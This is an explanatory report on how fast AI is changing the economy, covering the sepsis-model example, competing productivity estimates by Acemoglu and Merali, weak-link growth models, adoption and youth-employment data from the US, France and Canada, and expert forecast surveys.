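Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes can kill, and a tool for predicting sepsis illustrates why. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treating it early saves lives. Epic, which sells medical-records software, built a model to warn hospital staff about patients at risk and claimed that it was 76–83% accurate. When researchers checked the model against the records of 38,455 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals, they found that it missed 67% of the 2,552 patients who had sepsis and that only 12% of its 6,971 warnings were correct (Mind Matters, 2021). Later research, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis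 detection* (2024), suggests that the model may have been relying on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. It did no better than chance when it had only data from before any tests or treatment.

The sepsis model does not quite fit the theory, though, because safety concerns did not slow its adoption much. Scientific American notes that hospitals across the United States had widely adopted it before the damaging evaluations came out. Safety concerns should have slowed adoption, and hospitals did not get the benefit they expected.

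### The position in November 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan restated their view in November 2026 together with Rishi Bommasani, when the three founded a research organisation called STABL. They now describe advanced AI as a transformative general-purpose technology and think that adapting to it will take dramatic institutional change. They still think the pace of the transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in capabilities. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had written that the AI community was nowhere close to AI that improves itself. They now take the possibility seriously enough to test for it, but their main argument is still that such AI could not remove obstacles outside the lab by redesigning itself.

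They place their position on a chart whose vertical axis shows how seriously someone takes AI's potential to transform society. The horizontal axis shows how seriously someone takes bottlenecks, the steps that AI does not speed up and that therefore limit the whole process.

- At the top left is what they call technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence will sweep the bottlenecks away. They attribute it to many AI company leaders, and also to some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing capabilities as the main way to stay safe.
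- At the bottom right are people who treat today's professions, rules and organisations as fixed and want to fit AI around them.
- Kapoor and colleagues put themselves at the top right, where people expect AI to be transformative and also expect the bottlenecks to matter.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine to show how their view differs from two others. A determinist expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases soon. A defender of the status quo replies that AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials but ask how to make them faster, for instance by testing some drugs in computer simulations or changing how regulators work. They also criticise people who resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

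The chart makes the people who drew it look good, since few would admit to ignoring either AI or the obstacles in its way. Amodei complains about one bottleneck, how slowly Congress works, so he might well put himself at the top right too. He disagrees with Kapoor and colleagues about how much the bottlenecks will hold back and for how long, which the chart doesn't measure.

### Acemoglu's estimate, and one thirty times as large

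Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made the best-known low estimate of AI's effect in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He relied on Hulten's theorem, a result about total factor productivity, which is output that the amount of labour and capital does not explain. For small changes, the gain in productivity equals the share of the economy's tasks that a technology affects, multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. His calculation has four steps:

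1. AI could affect 19.9% of tasks.
2. Within ten years, firms will find it profitable to use AI on about 23% of those, which is 4.6% of all tasks.
3. AI saves 27% of the labour cost of each task. Labour makes up a little over half of the total cost, so the total saving is about 14%.
4. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66% higher productivity after ten years, or less than 0.1 of a percentage point a year.

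Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci explain in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) that Acemoglu was also cautious because most of the measured savings come from tasks that are fairly easy for AI. He expected AI to help less with complex work that depends on context.

In December 2025, the Yale economist Merali put new numbers into the same framework and got about 20% (*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*). He had run an experiment in which more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks either without AI or with one of 13 language models. Those with AI earned 81% more per minute in basic pay, which depended on how fast they worked, and experts graded their work higher. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by a further 8%. Merali extended that trend to the middle of the coming decade, when workers with AI would be 175% more productive than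 those without it. He multiplied that 175% by 19.9% of tasks and by labour's 57% share of costs to get his estimate.

Two inputs explain nearly all of the gap. Merali's figure for AI's effect on labour is 6.5 times as large as Acemoglu's. His figure for the share of tasks affected is 4.3 times as large, because he assumes that AI will be profitable on every task it can affect.

However, much of the first difference is a mistake. The formula calls for a cost saving, and Merali uses a productivity gain. A worker who is 175% more productive needs 36% of the time for each task, which cuts the labour cost by 64%. Nothing can cut a cost by 175%. With 64% in the formula, the answer falls from 20% to about 7%. (Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes. If firms could easily shift towards the work that AI makes cheaper, a saving this large might yield 12%.)

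The next table applies the corrected formula to each combination of inputs, with labour at 57% of costs throughout.

| Where firms use AI | 27% labour saving (Acemoglu) | 45% saving (Merali's experiment) | 64% saving (Merali's projection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the 4.6% of tasks that Acemoglu expects to be profitable | 0.7% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| On all 19.9% | 3.1% | 5.1% | 7.2% |

The 45% saving is the best supported of these inputs. Merali randomly assigned people to use AI and paid them well for good work, and his sample is recent. But the tasks took only about 26 minutes on average, and he found no clear gain on tasks that required several steps with other software. His participants used plain chatbots with few tools, so today's agents might do better. The 64% figure is less certain because it assumes the 8% yearly improvement will continue for another five years.

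The share of tasks for which AI is worth its cost matters more than either, and the evidence for it is the weakest. Merali assumes 100% because running a model costs almost nothing compared with a professional's salary. That leaves out the expensive parts, such as checking the output and reorganising the work around it, which are the focus of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Acemoglu's 23% is a projection from 2024, and AI has become much cheaper and more capable since then. The true share is probably between the figures in the two rows and should rise over the decade.

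Both economists also use the same 2023 estimate that AI could affect 19.9% of tasks. If today's models can affect twice as many tasks, every figure in the table doubles. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's other choices in 2024 and arrived at 0.7 of a percentage point a year, or about 7% over the decade.

The framework leaves out new products and any speed-up of research, including AI research. Merali therefore suggests that his 20% estimate may be a lower bound. He may be right that the method misses the most important effects, but that does not make the estimate any more reliable.

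### What bottlenecks do to growth

Acemoglu's method suits small changes. For large ones, looking at the work AI leaves for people is more useful. If AI removes half of the labour needed for every product, and the freed workers do the remaining work, output per worker doubles. If AI removes 80%, output per worker rises to five times its original level. In general, removing a share s of the labour multiplies output per worker by 1/(1 − s).

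| Labour removed from every product | Output per worker | Annual growth if it takes 20 years | Annual growth if it takes 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 3.5% | 15% |
| 80% | 5 times | 8.4% | 38% |
| 95% | 20 times | 16% | 82% |

Two people who agree that AI will eventually remove 80% of the labour can therefore disagree about whether growth will be remarkable or unprecedented. The last steps also raise output the most. Going from 80% to 95% multiplies output by four, while removing the first half of the labour only doubles it, so a few tasks that are hard to automate can hold back most of the gain.

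The example generously assumes that AI cuts labour equally in every product. Charles Jones studies what happens when AI does some tasks perfectly and others not at all. He calls the remaining tasks "weak links", since a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. His working paper *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) gives computers as an example. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive, because someone must still decide what to calculate. An earlier paper by Aghion, Jones and Jones makes the general point that growth may depend less on what we are good at than on what is essential and hard to improve.

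Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn this into a formula. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even unlimited amounts of some tasks leave total output finite. If σ is 1 or more, making a single task infinitely productive makes output infinite.

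| σ | Gain from unlimited software (2% of GDP) | Gain from unlimited cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer σ = 0.3, which gives an 18% gain from cognitive work in their draft. The figure in the published version of Jones's essay is 19%, according to *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay.

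These gains are so small partly because the formula holds the rest of the economy fixed, so the people who used to do the cognitive work add nothing elsewhere. If they and all the other freed resources could move to the remaining tasks, automating a third of the economy would raise output by at least 50%, as in the simpler example above. But workers need time to retrain, for example from accountant to electrician, so 19% may be a fair guide to the first few years and too low for the longer run.

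Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation produces new ideas and new ideas produce more automation. If AI continues the pattern of past automation in American business, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at a constant growth rate. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person. In a talk in May, Jones updated the 2040 growth figure for this faster case to 13%. The fast simulation starts with growth of more than 4%, twice the historical average, so its starting point differs from the actual economy when AI arrived.

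Jones and Tonetti's account of past automation is uncertain because they asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they call heroic. In their baseline, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, that lower bound falls to 0.1 percentage points, and the slow simulation loses much of its basis.

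Weak links may also explain why radiologists still have jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists. Jones points out that there are now more radiologists and that they earn more, which he attributes to the parts of their job other than reading scans. Narayanan is less sure of this explanation. Nobody seems to have identified an ability in which radiologists outperform AI, and he wonders whether jobs are more than bundles of tasks.

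Although Jones expects the transformation to take decades, he thinks AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

### Can AI remove the bottlenecks itself?

The weak-link models assume that people remain slow at tasks that machines have not taken over. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement about growth to how seriously each side takes such constraints. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a post on the Bayesian Investor blog, forecasts that robots will do general labour as well as a typical person by around 2030. It argues that once people are no longer the weak links, the value of σ for human tasks stops mattering and other limits, such as energy, constrain growth instead. It forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040.

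His logic is sound, but his evidence for the date is thin. He relies heavily on METR's chart of task lengths, which covers software and research, and simply asserts that the pattern will extend to physical work. A model by Davidson and colleagues, which Bazzichi and colleagues summarise, supports a more modest version of his point. In that model, growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads across tasks fast enough.

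Some bottlenecks may be the people who use AI. In Merali's experiment, stronger models did better on analytical tasks when they worked alone, and the best scored above 6 out of 7. People working with AI scored about 4.3 whichever model they had, so those with the best models produced worse work than the models did alone. A firm could remove this bottleneck by letting the AI work alone. That would be easiest for short tasks with clear standards, like those in the experiment, and much harder where someone has to be accountable for the result.

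Kapoor and colleagues accept part of this argument. They think bottlenecks can and should shrink, and their drug-trial example is a proposal for shrinking one, but they expect people to do this by reforming institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor argued earlier that better capabilities will not overcome the barriers to diffusion. That seems too strong as a general rule. A hospital may distrust an AI system because it makes too many errors, and a better model would remove that barrier.

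### Does software spread faster than electricity did?

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to the essay, argues that smartphones, search engines and social media, which all took off within years, are better comparisons for AI than electricity. A factory needed motors, wiring and often a new building before it could benefit from electricity, whereas a company can start using a new AI model on the day of its release.

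Narayanan and Kapoor disagree. They say that software reaches people quickly, but people still need time to change how they work and learn to avoid the risks. An August 2024 survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they pointed out that this use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. One objection is that such surveys miss the AI that companies build into their own systems, and probably the heaviest users too.

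AI took over most coding at the leading labs within about four years, much faster than electricity was adopted. But programmers can test what AI writes, and they rarely need a regulator's permission to use it. Hospitals have neither advantage, and most of the economy lacks at least one of them. The electricity comparison probably overstates how long the first wave of adoption will take, but it is a more convincing guide to how long the reorganisation that follows will take.

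*AI is Not Normal Technology* also concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to right than wrong in doubting that the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. It objects mainly to the word "normal", arguing that because AI can replace human thinking, even a slow change could lead to an outcome that no earlier technology has produced. Narayanan and Kapoor say they do not know what comes after the world they describe, so the two sides disagree less about the distant future than their papers' titles suggest.

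### Dangers that do not wait for adoption

Higher productivity requires thousands of firms to reorganise, whereas one attacker with a capable model can carry out a cyberattack. Jones argues from his own theory that if an economy depends on every link in a chain, breaking one link can do great damage. He gives the example of someone using an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab. Weak links can therefore delay the benefits of AI and also make its harms arrive sooner.

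This is a serious problem for anyone who concludes that there is plenty of time because the economy will change slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor sometimes lean toward that conclusion. They have written that risks, like benefits, arise when people deploy AI, so society need not worry as much about how fast capabilities develop. That is true of risks that grow with the number of users, such as AI companions that harm the people who rely on them. But a single deployment of a misused model may be enough to cause harm, and the time available then depends on how fast capabilities improve and who can get hold of them.

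Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI brings risks, and that making models safe is only one part of the broad set of defences needed. But they would rely on different defences from many people who expect fast change. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they put more weight on society's ability to withstand an attack than on keeping the models from attackers.

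## What has AI changed in the economy so far?

Four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, AI has clearly changed investment and some prices in the United States. Its effects on jobs and productivity are so small that economists struggle to separate them from other changes. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reach this conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a staff paper from the US Federal Reserve Board. They published it in November but did most of the analysis in June, so the results don't reflect models released since then.

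They think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity, and that most of the change in the labour market is still to come.

### Many people use AI, but few use it much

More than half of working-age Americans had used generative AI, which produces text, code or images, by August 2025, according to *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026). Estimates of its use in business vary widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three American surveys, and *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* (American Action Forum) summarises a separate survey of nearly 6,000 senior managers in four countries.

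| Who answered | What the figure means | Share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US firms (Census Bureau) | Firms that use AI | 18% | End of 2025 | Allen |
| US individuals | Use of generative AI for work | 41% | November 2025 | Allen |
| Senior leaders of US firms | Share of the labour force at firms that have adopted AI | 78% | November 2025 | Allen |
| Senior managers in four countries | Firms that use AI | 69% | November 2025 to January 2026 | American Action Forum |

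The surveys count different things. Suppose one company with 1,000 employees uses AI and nine companies with 10 employees each do not. Then 10% of the firms use AI, but 92% of the employees work at a firm that does. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) found that larger firms in the Census data do tend to adopt AI more often.

Adoption is also rising quickly. In the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's annual survey of businesses in its region, more than 60% of service firms and about half of manufacturers used AI in 2026, up from 40% and 26% a year earlier, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026). But these firms generally spend modestly on AI, and only a small share of their workers use it much. Carollo and colleagues likewise find that most firms nationally use AI lightly or not at all. The St. Louis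 Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), based on a survey of individual work tasks, describes workplace use as "widespread but shallow".

AI could already do more than people use it for. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) that in 47% of US occupations, today's models could make at least half of a worker's tasks much quicker. They had a language model act as a worker using a chatbot, then added up the time saved at each step. For 79% of the tasks with substantial savings, Anthropic's records showed little use of its model Claude. Apart from limits that any chatbot has, such as being unable to lift things, the main obstacles were privacy and company systems that the chatbot could not access.

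These estimates rely on a language model's assessment of what a job involves, and people may use other companies' models for the tasks they rarely use Claude for. Still, the gap is large and supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that the use of AI lags well behind what it can do. Better models alone would not remove either of the main obstacles.

### AI has raised prices so far

So far AI has mostly raised prices, because companies building data centres are competing for chips and electrical equipment, although a technology that makes production cheaper should eventually lower them. O'Trakoun (2026) reports in *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation* that in April 2026 US producers of semiconductors and other electronic components charged 26% more than a year earlier, the biggest increase since records began in 1984. Prices of switchgear, which controls the flow of electricity, rose at double-digit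 rates.

Consumer prices for computer software and accessories have risen too. In May, they were 14.5% higher than a year earlier, another record increase. This category makes up just over 1% of consumer spending, so it added about 0.15 percentage points to overall inflation.

Part of that 14.5% increase may be a measurement error. If a software company adds an AI assistant to a product and raises the price, the official index records the higher price but not the improvement. The official figures would then understate real output, though not by much. Even if the whole increase reflected better software, real consumer spending would be only about 0.15% higher than reported.

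Higher chip prices show that companies expect AI to pay off, but prices would rise just as much if those companies were wrong. Federal Reserve Vice Chair Philip Jefferson said in a November speech that AI was pushing up demand and inflation, and that productivity gains might lower prices "in the future", but he gave no date (Schneider, 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*).

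### Total employment has held up

Economists call an occupation "exposed" if AI could do or speed up many of its tasks. People in exposed occupations will not necessarily lose their jobs. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, said in October that AI would affect around 40% of jobs worldwide over time, including jobs it improves (Associated Press, *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns*, 2026).

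The most detailed American evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) studies a fixed set of ADP's client firms with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. Employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, compared with about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. That may be a mild slowdown, but it is far from mass unemployment among office workers.

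### The 19% gap for young Americans

Young workers have done worse in the occupations most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. That puts employment in the more exposed jobs about 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, compared with 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

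The 19% measures the gap in young people's employment between more and less exposed jobs, not the share of their jobs that AI has destroyed. A graduate who takes a less exposed job instead of programming lowers employment in one group and raises it in the other, which widens the gap even though nobody is out of work. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2%, although employment grew in every older age group.

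Several details do point to AI. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where AI mostly supports the worker. Firms have mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. Young workers also lost ground in jobs that depend on what Brynjolfsson and colleagues call codified knowledge, the kind found in the textbooks and written procedures that language models learn from.

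But Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured AI's effect, and there are other possible causes:

- **Interest rates.** Economists at Google blamed higher rates, as Fortune reported in June 2026. The gap survives an adjustment for occupations' exposure to rates, and it kept widening long after rates peaked.
- **Remote work.** Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that’s spiking youth unemployment?*, describes research suggesting that working from home gives employers less reason to hire young people. Many jobs that people can do from home are also exposed to AI. The gap survives an adjustment for this too.
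- **Education.** The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for how much education each occupation requires. Something other than AI may have reduced demand for graduates, or AI may be reducing it because it does graduates' work. The adjustment cannot tell these apart.
- **A general hiring slump.** US job creation was close to zero over the course of 2025, as the Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026), in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, pointed out. When firms stop hiring, people looking for a first job suffer most. A slump alone would not explain why exposed jobs did worse, unless firms in those fields had also hired too many people during the pandemic.

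The timing also makes it harder to attribute the decline to AI. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, cites other studies that found less hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain from 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of November that year, so any decline that began before then must have had another cause at first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find some differences between exposed and other jobs before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic, though these had largely disappeared by November 2022.

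The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues summarise their revised paper, traces the difference mainly to education, health care and public administration. AI probably explains part of the gap, because interest rates and remote work do not explain such a sharp contrast between tasks that AI takes over and tasks it supports. But that part could be well below half.

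### France and Canada

Researchers at France's central bank and several universities studied hiring, rather than the number of people employed, in more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Since late 2022, firms have cut permanent hiring of young people more sharply in occupations where generative AI can do or assist with more of the tasks. Actu Alt Plus' *L’IA va-t-elle supprimer des emplois ?* (2026) reports a 28% fall in the most exposed occupations. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

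Banque de France's *Generative AI* also reports that total employment at firms using AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere, and that fewer permanent contracts ended. If employees stay in their jobs longer, young people find fewer openings even if AI replaces nobody. That could explain part of the fall in hiring, though it would also have to explain why hiring fell most in jobs exposed to AI. Remote work is another possible explanation. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) points out that the occupations where junior hiring fell also tend to be ones that people can do from home.

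Statistics Canada, however, found little evidence that AI was to blame for falling youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026) adds that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. At least part of the fall must therefore have a cause that affects young people in all kinds of work. AI could still have made the fall worse in exposed jobs, but in Canada any such effect was too small to show up as a broad pattern.

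The three studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. None found a large fall in total employment. Young people have had more trouble getting hired in all three countries, but the studies disagree about how much AI has to do with it. Employment, which the American study measures, also changes more slowly than hiring. If a firm with 100 junior employees normally replaces 20 of them a year and cuts its hiring by 28%, it ends the year with only about 6% fewer juniors.

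### Productivity rose, but probably not because of AI

US productivity growth has picked up in recent years. Carollo and colleagues think the causes mostly predate the spread of generative AI. The economist Alex Imas disagrees. In his March 2026 update of *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, he saw signs of gains from AI in a large upward revision to the official data.

Comparing industries is a better test of AI's effect than looking at the national total. If AI is behind the improvement in productivity, industries with many exposed jobs should be pulling ahead. Soto and colleagues divided the economy into three groups by exposure, with information, finance and professional services in the most exposed group. Productivity grew faster in that group, but the trends in all three were fairly steady, with no clear acceleration in the most exposed industries since generative AI arrived.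 This favours Carollo and colleagues' reading over Imas's.

*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at US firms, who reported larger productivity gains from AI than the researchers could measure. The executives may be too optimistic, or they may be noticing improvements that have not yet increased sales.

### Why productivity can lag behind adoption

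The simplest reason is that people use AI for only a small share of their work. In Merali's experiment, people with AI needed about 45% less time for each task. Suppose workers across the economy save that much time on tasks done with AI, but use it for only 2% of all work, which is within the range of survey estimates from 2024. That would free 0.9% of labour and raise output per hour by about the same percentage. Spread over three and a half years, the gain is about a quarter of a percentage point a year, which normal fluctuations can easily hide. If people used AI for 10% of all work, the gain would be 4.7%, which economists would have noticed.

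Bottlenecks can also waste the time AI saves, for instance when finished code has to wait for a colleague to check it. Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee in June that gains on individual tasks do not automatically raise a firm's productivity.

Another explanation is the "productivity J-curve", which Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described in 2021. A firm that adopts a new technology first has to train its staff and redesign its work. Official statistics count this investment poorly because the firm does not buy a machine or a building. Measured productivity therefore falls at first and rises later, roughly like the letter J.

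For example, a hypothetical firm has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 a year, so its output is $10 million. It adopts AI and has five employees spend a year rewriting procedures and training the others. Output falls to $9.5 million and measured productivity drops by 5%, even though the five have produced something of lasting value. The next year, all 100 return to their normal work and produce 10% more than they originally did, or $11 million. Measured productivity rises by 16%, although the firm is only 10% more productive than before it adopted AI.

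Such investment can hide growth only while it is rising as a share of the economy. If uncounted spending on reorganisation rises from nothing to 1% of GDP within a year, official growth is about a percentage point too low that year, but roughly right again afterwards if the spending stays at 1%. The firms in the New York Fed's survey invest only modestly in AI, so they are probably not reorganising enough to hide a boom. For now, light use of AI explains the missing productivity gains better than the J-curve does, but the J-curve may matter more once firms start to redesign their work around AI.

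Official statistics also scatter AI's own output across many industries. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) propose an "AI GDP" to track the total. For the United States, they estimate that spending on computing power for AI grew by over 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, and that AI output, adjusted for better chips and algorithms, grew by more than 2,000% a year.

Their estimate shows how fast the supply of AI is growing, but twenty times as much AI does not make its users twenty times better off, because firms buy much of it as an input to something else. If a law firm runs twenty times as many searches but serves the same number of clients just as well as before, it produces no more legal services.

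### What the data can decide

By mid-2026, AI had not caused mass unemployment in the United States or visibly raised national productivity. Many businesses, however, had started using it within a year.

Economic statistics cannot yet show whether the transformation will be slow or fast. Early statistics should show wide but light use and little change in productivity whether AI is spreading slowly, as electricity did, or is about to automate most office work. Wan and colleagues' results somewhat favour slow diffusion, since people were leaving useful abilities unused. The rapid rise in adoption in the New York region suggests faster change. Neither is strong evidence about what firms would do with AI that can handle a whole job unaided.

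Three measurements could separate the explanations.

| Measurement | If AI spreads slowly | If a fast change is starting | When results come out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity in highly exposed industries compared with others | The gap follows its old trend | The gap widens for several quarters in a row | Quarterly; figures for all of 2027 in spring 2028 |
| How much of a firm's staff uses AI, and for how much of their work | Most firms have a few heavy users | Heavy use spreads to most staff within a year or two | New York Fed's next annual survey, probably in autumn 2027 |
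| Employment in exposed jobs by age | The gap stays limited to the young and to hiring | Workers over 25 fall behind and firms start dismissing people | Monthly |

Soto and colleagues also recommend watching productivity by industry and the jobs of exposed workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now update their employment figures every month, so an effect on older workers would probably appear in them first. That effect would also be the easiest to misread, because higher interest rates could reduce hiring in some of the same occupations, and Schneider reported in November that the Federal Reserve was expected to raise rates in December 2026.

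Productivity by industry is more informative, because neither a hiring freeze nor expensive credit would normally make finance and software firms produce much more per hour. But the quarterly figures fluctuate, and statisticians revise them. If productivity in industries exposed to AI began rising sharply in mid-2027, economists probably could not be confident about it until well into 2028.

Even then, flat productivity figures would not refute the forecasters who expect the fastest progress. Lifland and colleagues forecast when AI will be able to automate all white-collar work. Flat productivity through 2028 would count against the further claim that firms put such AI to work as soon as it exists.

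## What do forecasters expect, and how much trust do their forecasts deserve?

Economic data will probably not settle the matter before 2028, so governments planning for the early 2030s have to rely partly on forecasts. The most detailed forecasts for the American economy come from Karger and colleagues, who surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and think tanks, 38 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took about eight hours, and respondents explained their reasoning in writing.

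### Three scenarios for 2030

Karger and colleagues described three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. The scenarios cover AI's abilities, whether or not anyone uses them, and an ability counts only if AI can perform it as cheaply and reliably as a person.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Does half of the freelance jobs that take an expert a day | Does almost all freelance jobs that take an expert five days | Outperforms every freelance engineer |
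| Research | Writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Runs labs that make rapid advances in solar cells | Cuts years of research to months or days |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Wash up as fast as people, and taxis drive anywhere a person can | Help in any home or factory in the world |

Economists on average gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The AI experts' averages were almost the same, with 16% for the rapid scenario. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario the lowest chance, 13%, and the public gave it the highest, 18%.

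### Growth and jobs

All four groups expected growth in the late 2020s to stay close to its recent rate. They differed more about the late 2040s, especially if AI progress is rapid.

| Median forecast of annual US growth | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
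| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

In the paper by Karger and colleagues, economists forecast annual growth of 3.5% under rapid AI progress. The abstract gives a figure of "around 4%" because it combines the economists' forecasts with those of AI experts. The economists' forecast is very uncertain. Their 80% interval runs from 1%, which is slower than today, to 7%, at which the economy would double in about ten years. Even 3.5% would be unusual. Karger and colleagues note that the United States last grew faster than that over a whole decade in 1992–2001.

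The economists said they were cautious mainly because they expect AI to be adopted slowly. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres.

The economists were more pessimistic about work. Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% at the start of 2025. The median economist expects it to fall to 61% in 2030 and 58.3% in 2050, or to 55% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid. Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs in the rapid scenario to AI. They estimated this by comparing it with the slow scenario, in which participation still falls to 59.2% by 2050. The difference of 4.2 percentage points equals about 11 million of today's adults, which they rounded down.

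Economists forecast unemployment of only 6% under rapid progress, even though they expect many people to leave the labour force. This is partly because people who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed. Amodei suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years.

### Experts disagree mostly about effects

Two economists may forecast different growth because they expect different AI, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. Karger and colleagues separated the two with a standard result in statistics. If Y is growth and S is the scenario, then

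Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

The first term is the average spread of outcomes that remains once someone knows which scenario has arrived. The second is the spread between the scenarios' expected outcomes. Karger and colleagues then divided each term into the uncertainty of individual economists and the differences between them. These are the shares for growth up to 2030:

| Source of variance | Each economist's own uncertainty | Differences between economists |
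|---|---|---|
| Effects of AI within a scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Which scenario arrives | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Differences between economists account for 16.4% of the variance, and nearly all of that comes from disagreement about effects. For labour force participation in 2050, this disagreement accounts for 40% of the variance.

A rough calculation shows why the scenario matters so little. The median economist expects annual growth up to 2030 of 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives 2.5%. Raising the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 50%, and shrinking the other two in proportion, would increase the forecast to only 2.8%. Keeping the chance at 14% but assuming that rapid progress meant growth of 15% a year would increase it to 4.1%.

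One weakness of the method is that two people who chose the same scenario may have imagined different AI. If so, some of their apparent disagreement about effects was about capabilities. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think it made little difference, because most respondents who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. They also had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios for this analysis, which hides disagreement about which of those two will arrive. Judging by the spread of the economists' answers, the merging probably shifts about two of the 16 percentage points, too little to change the result.

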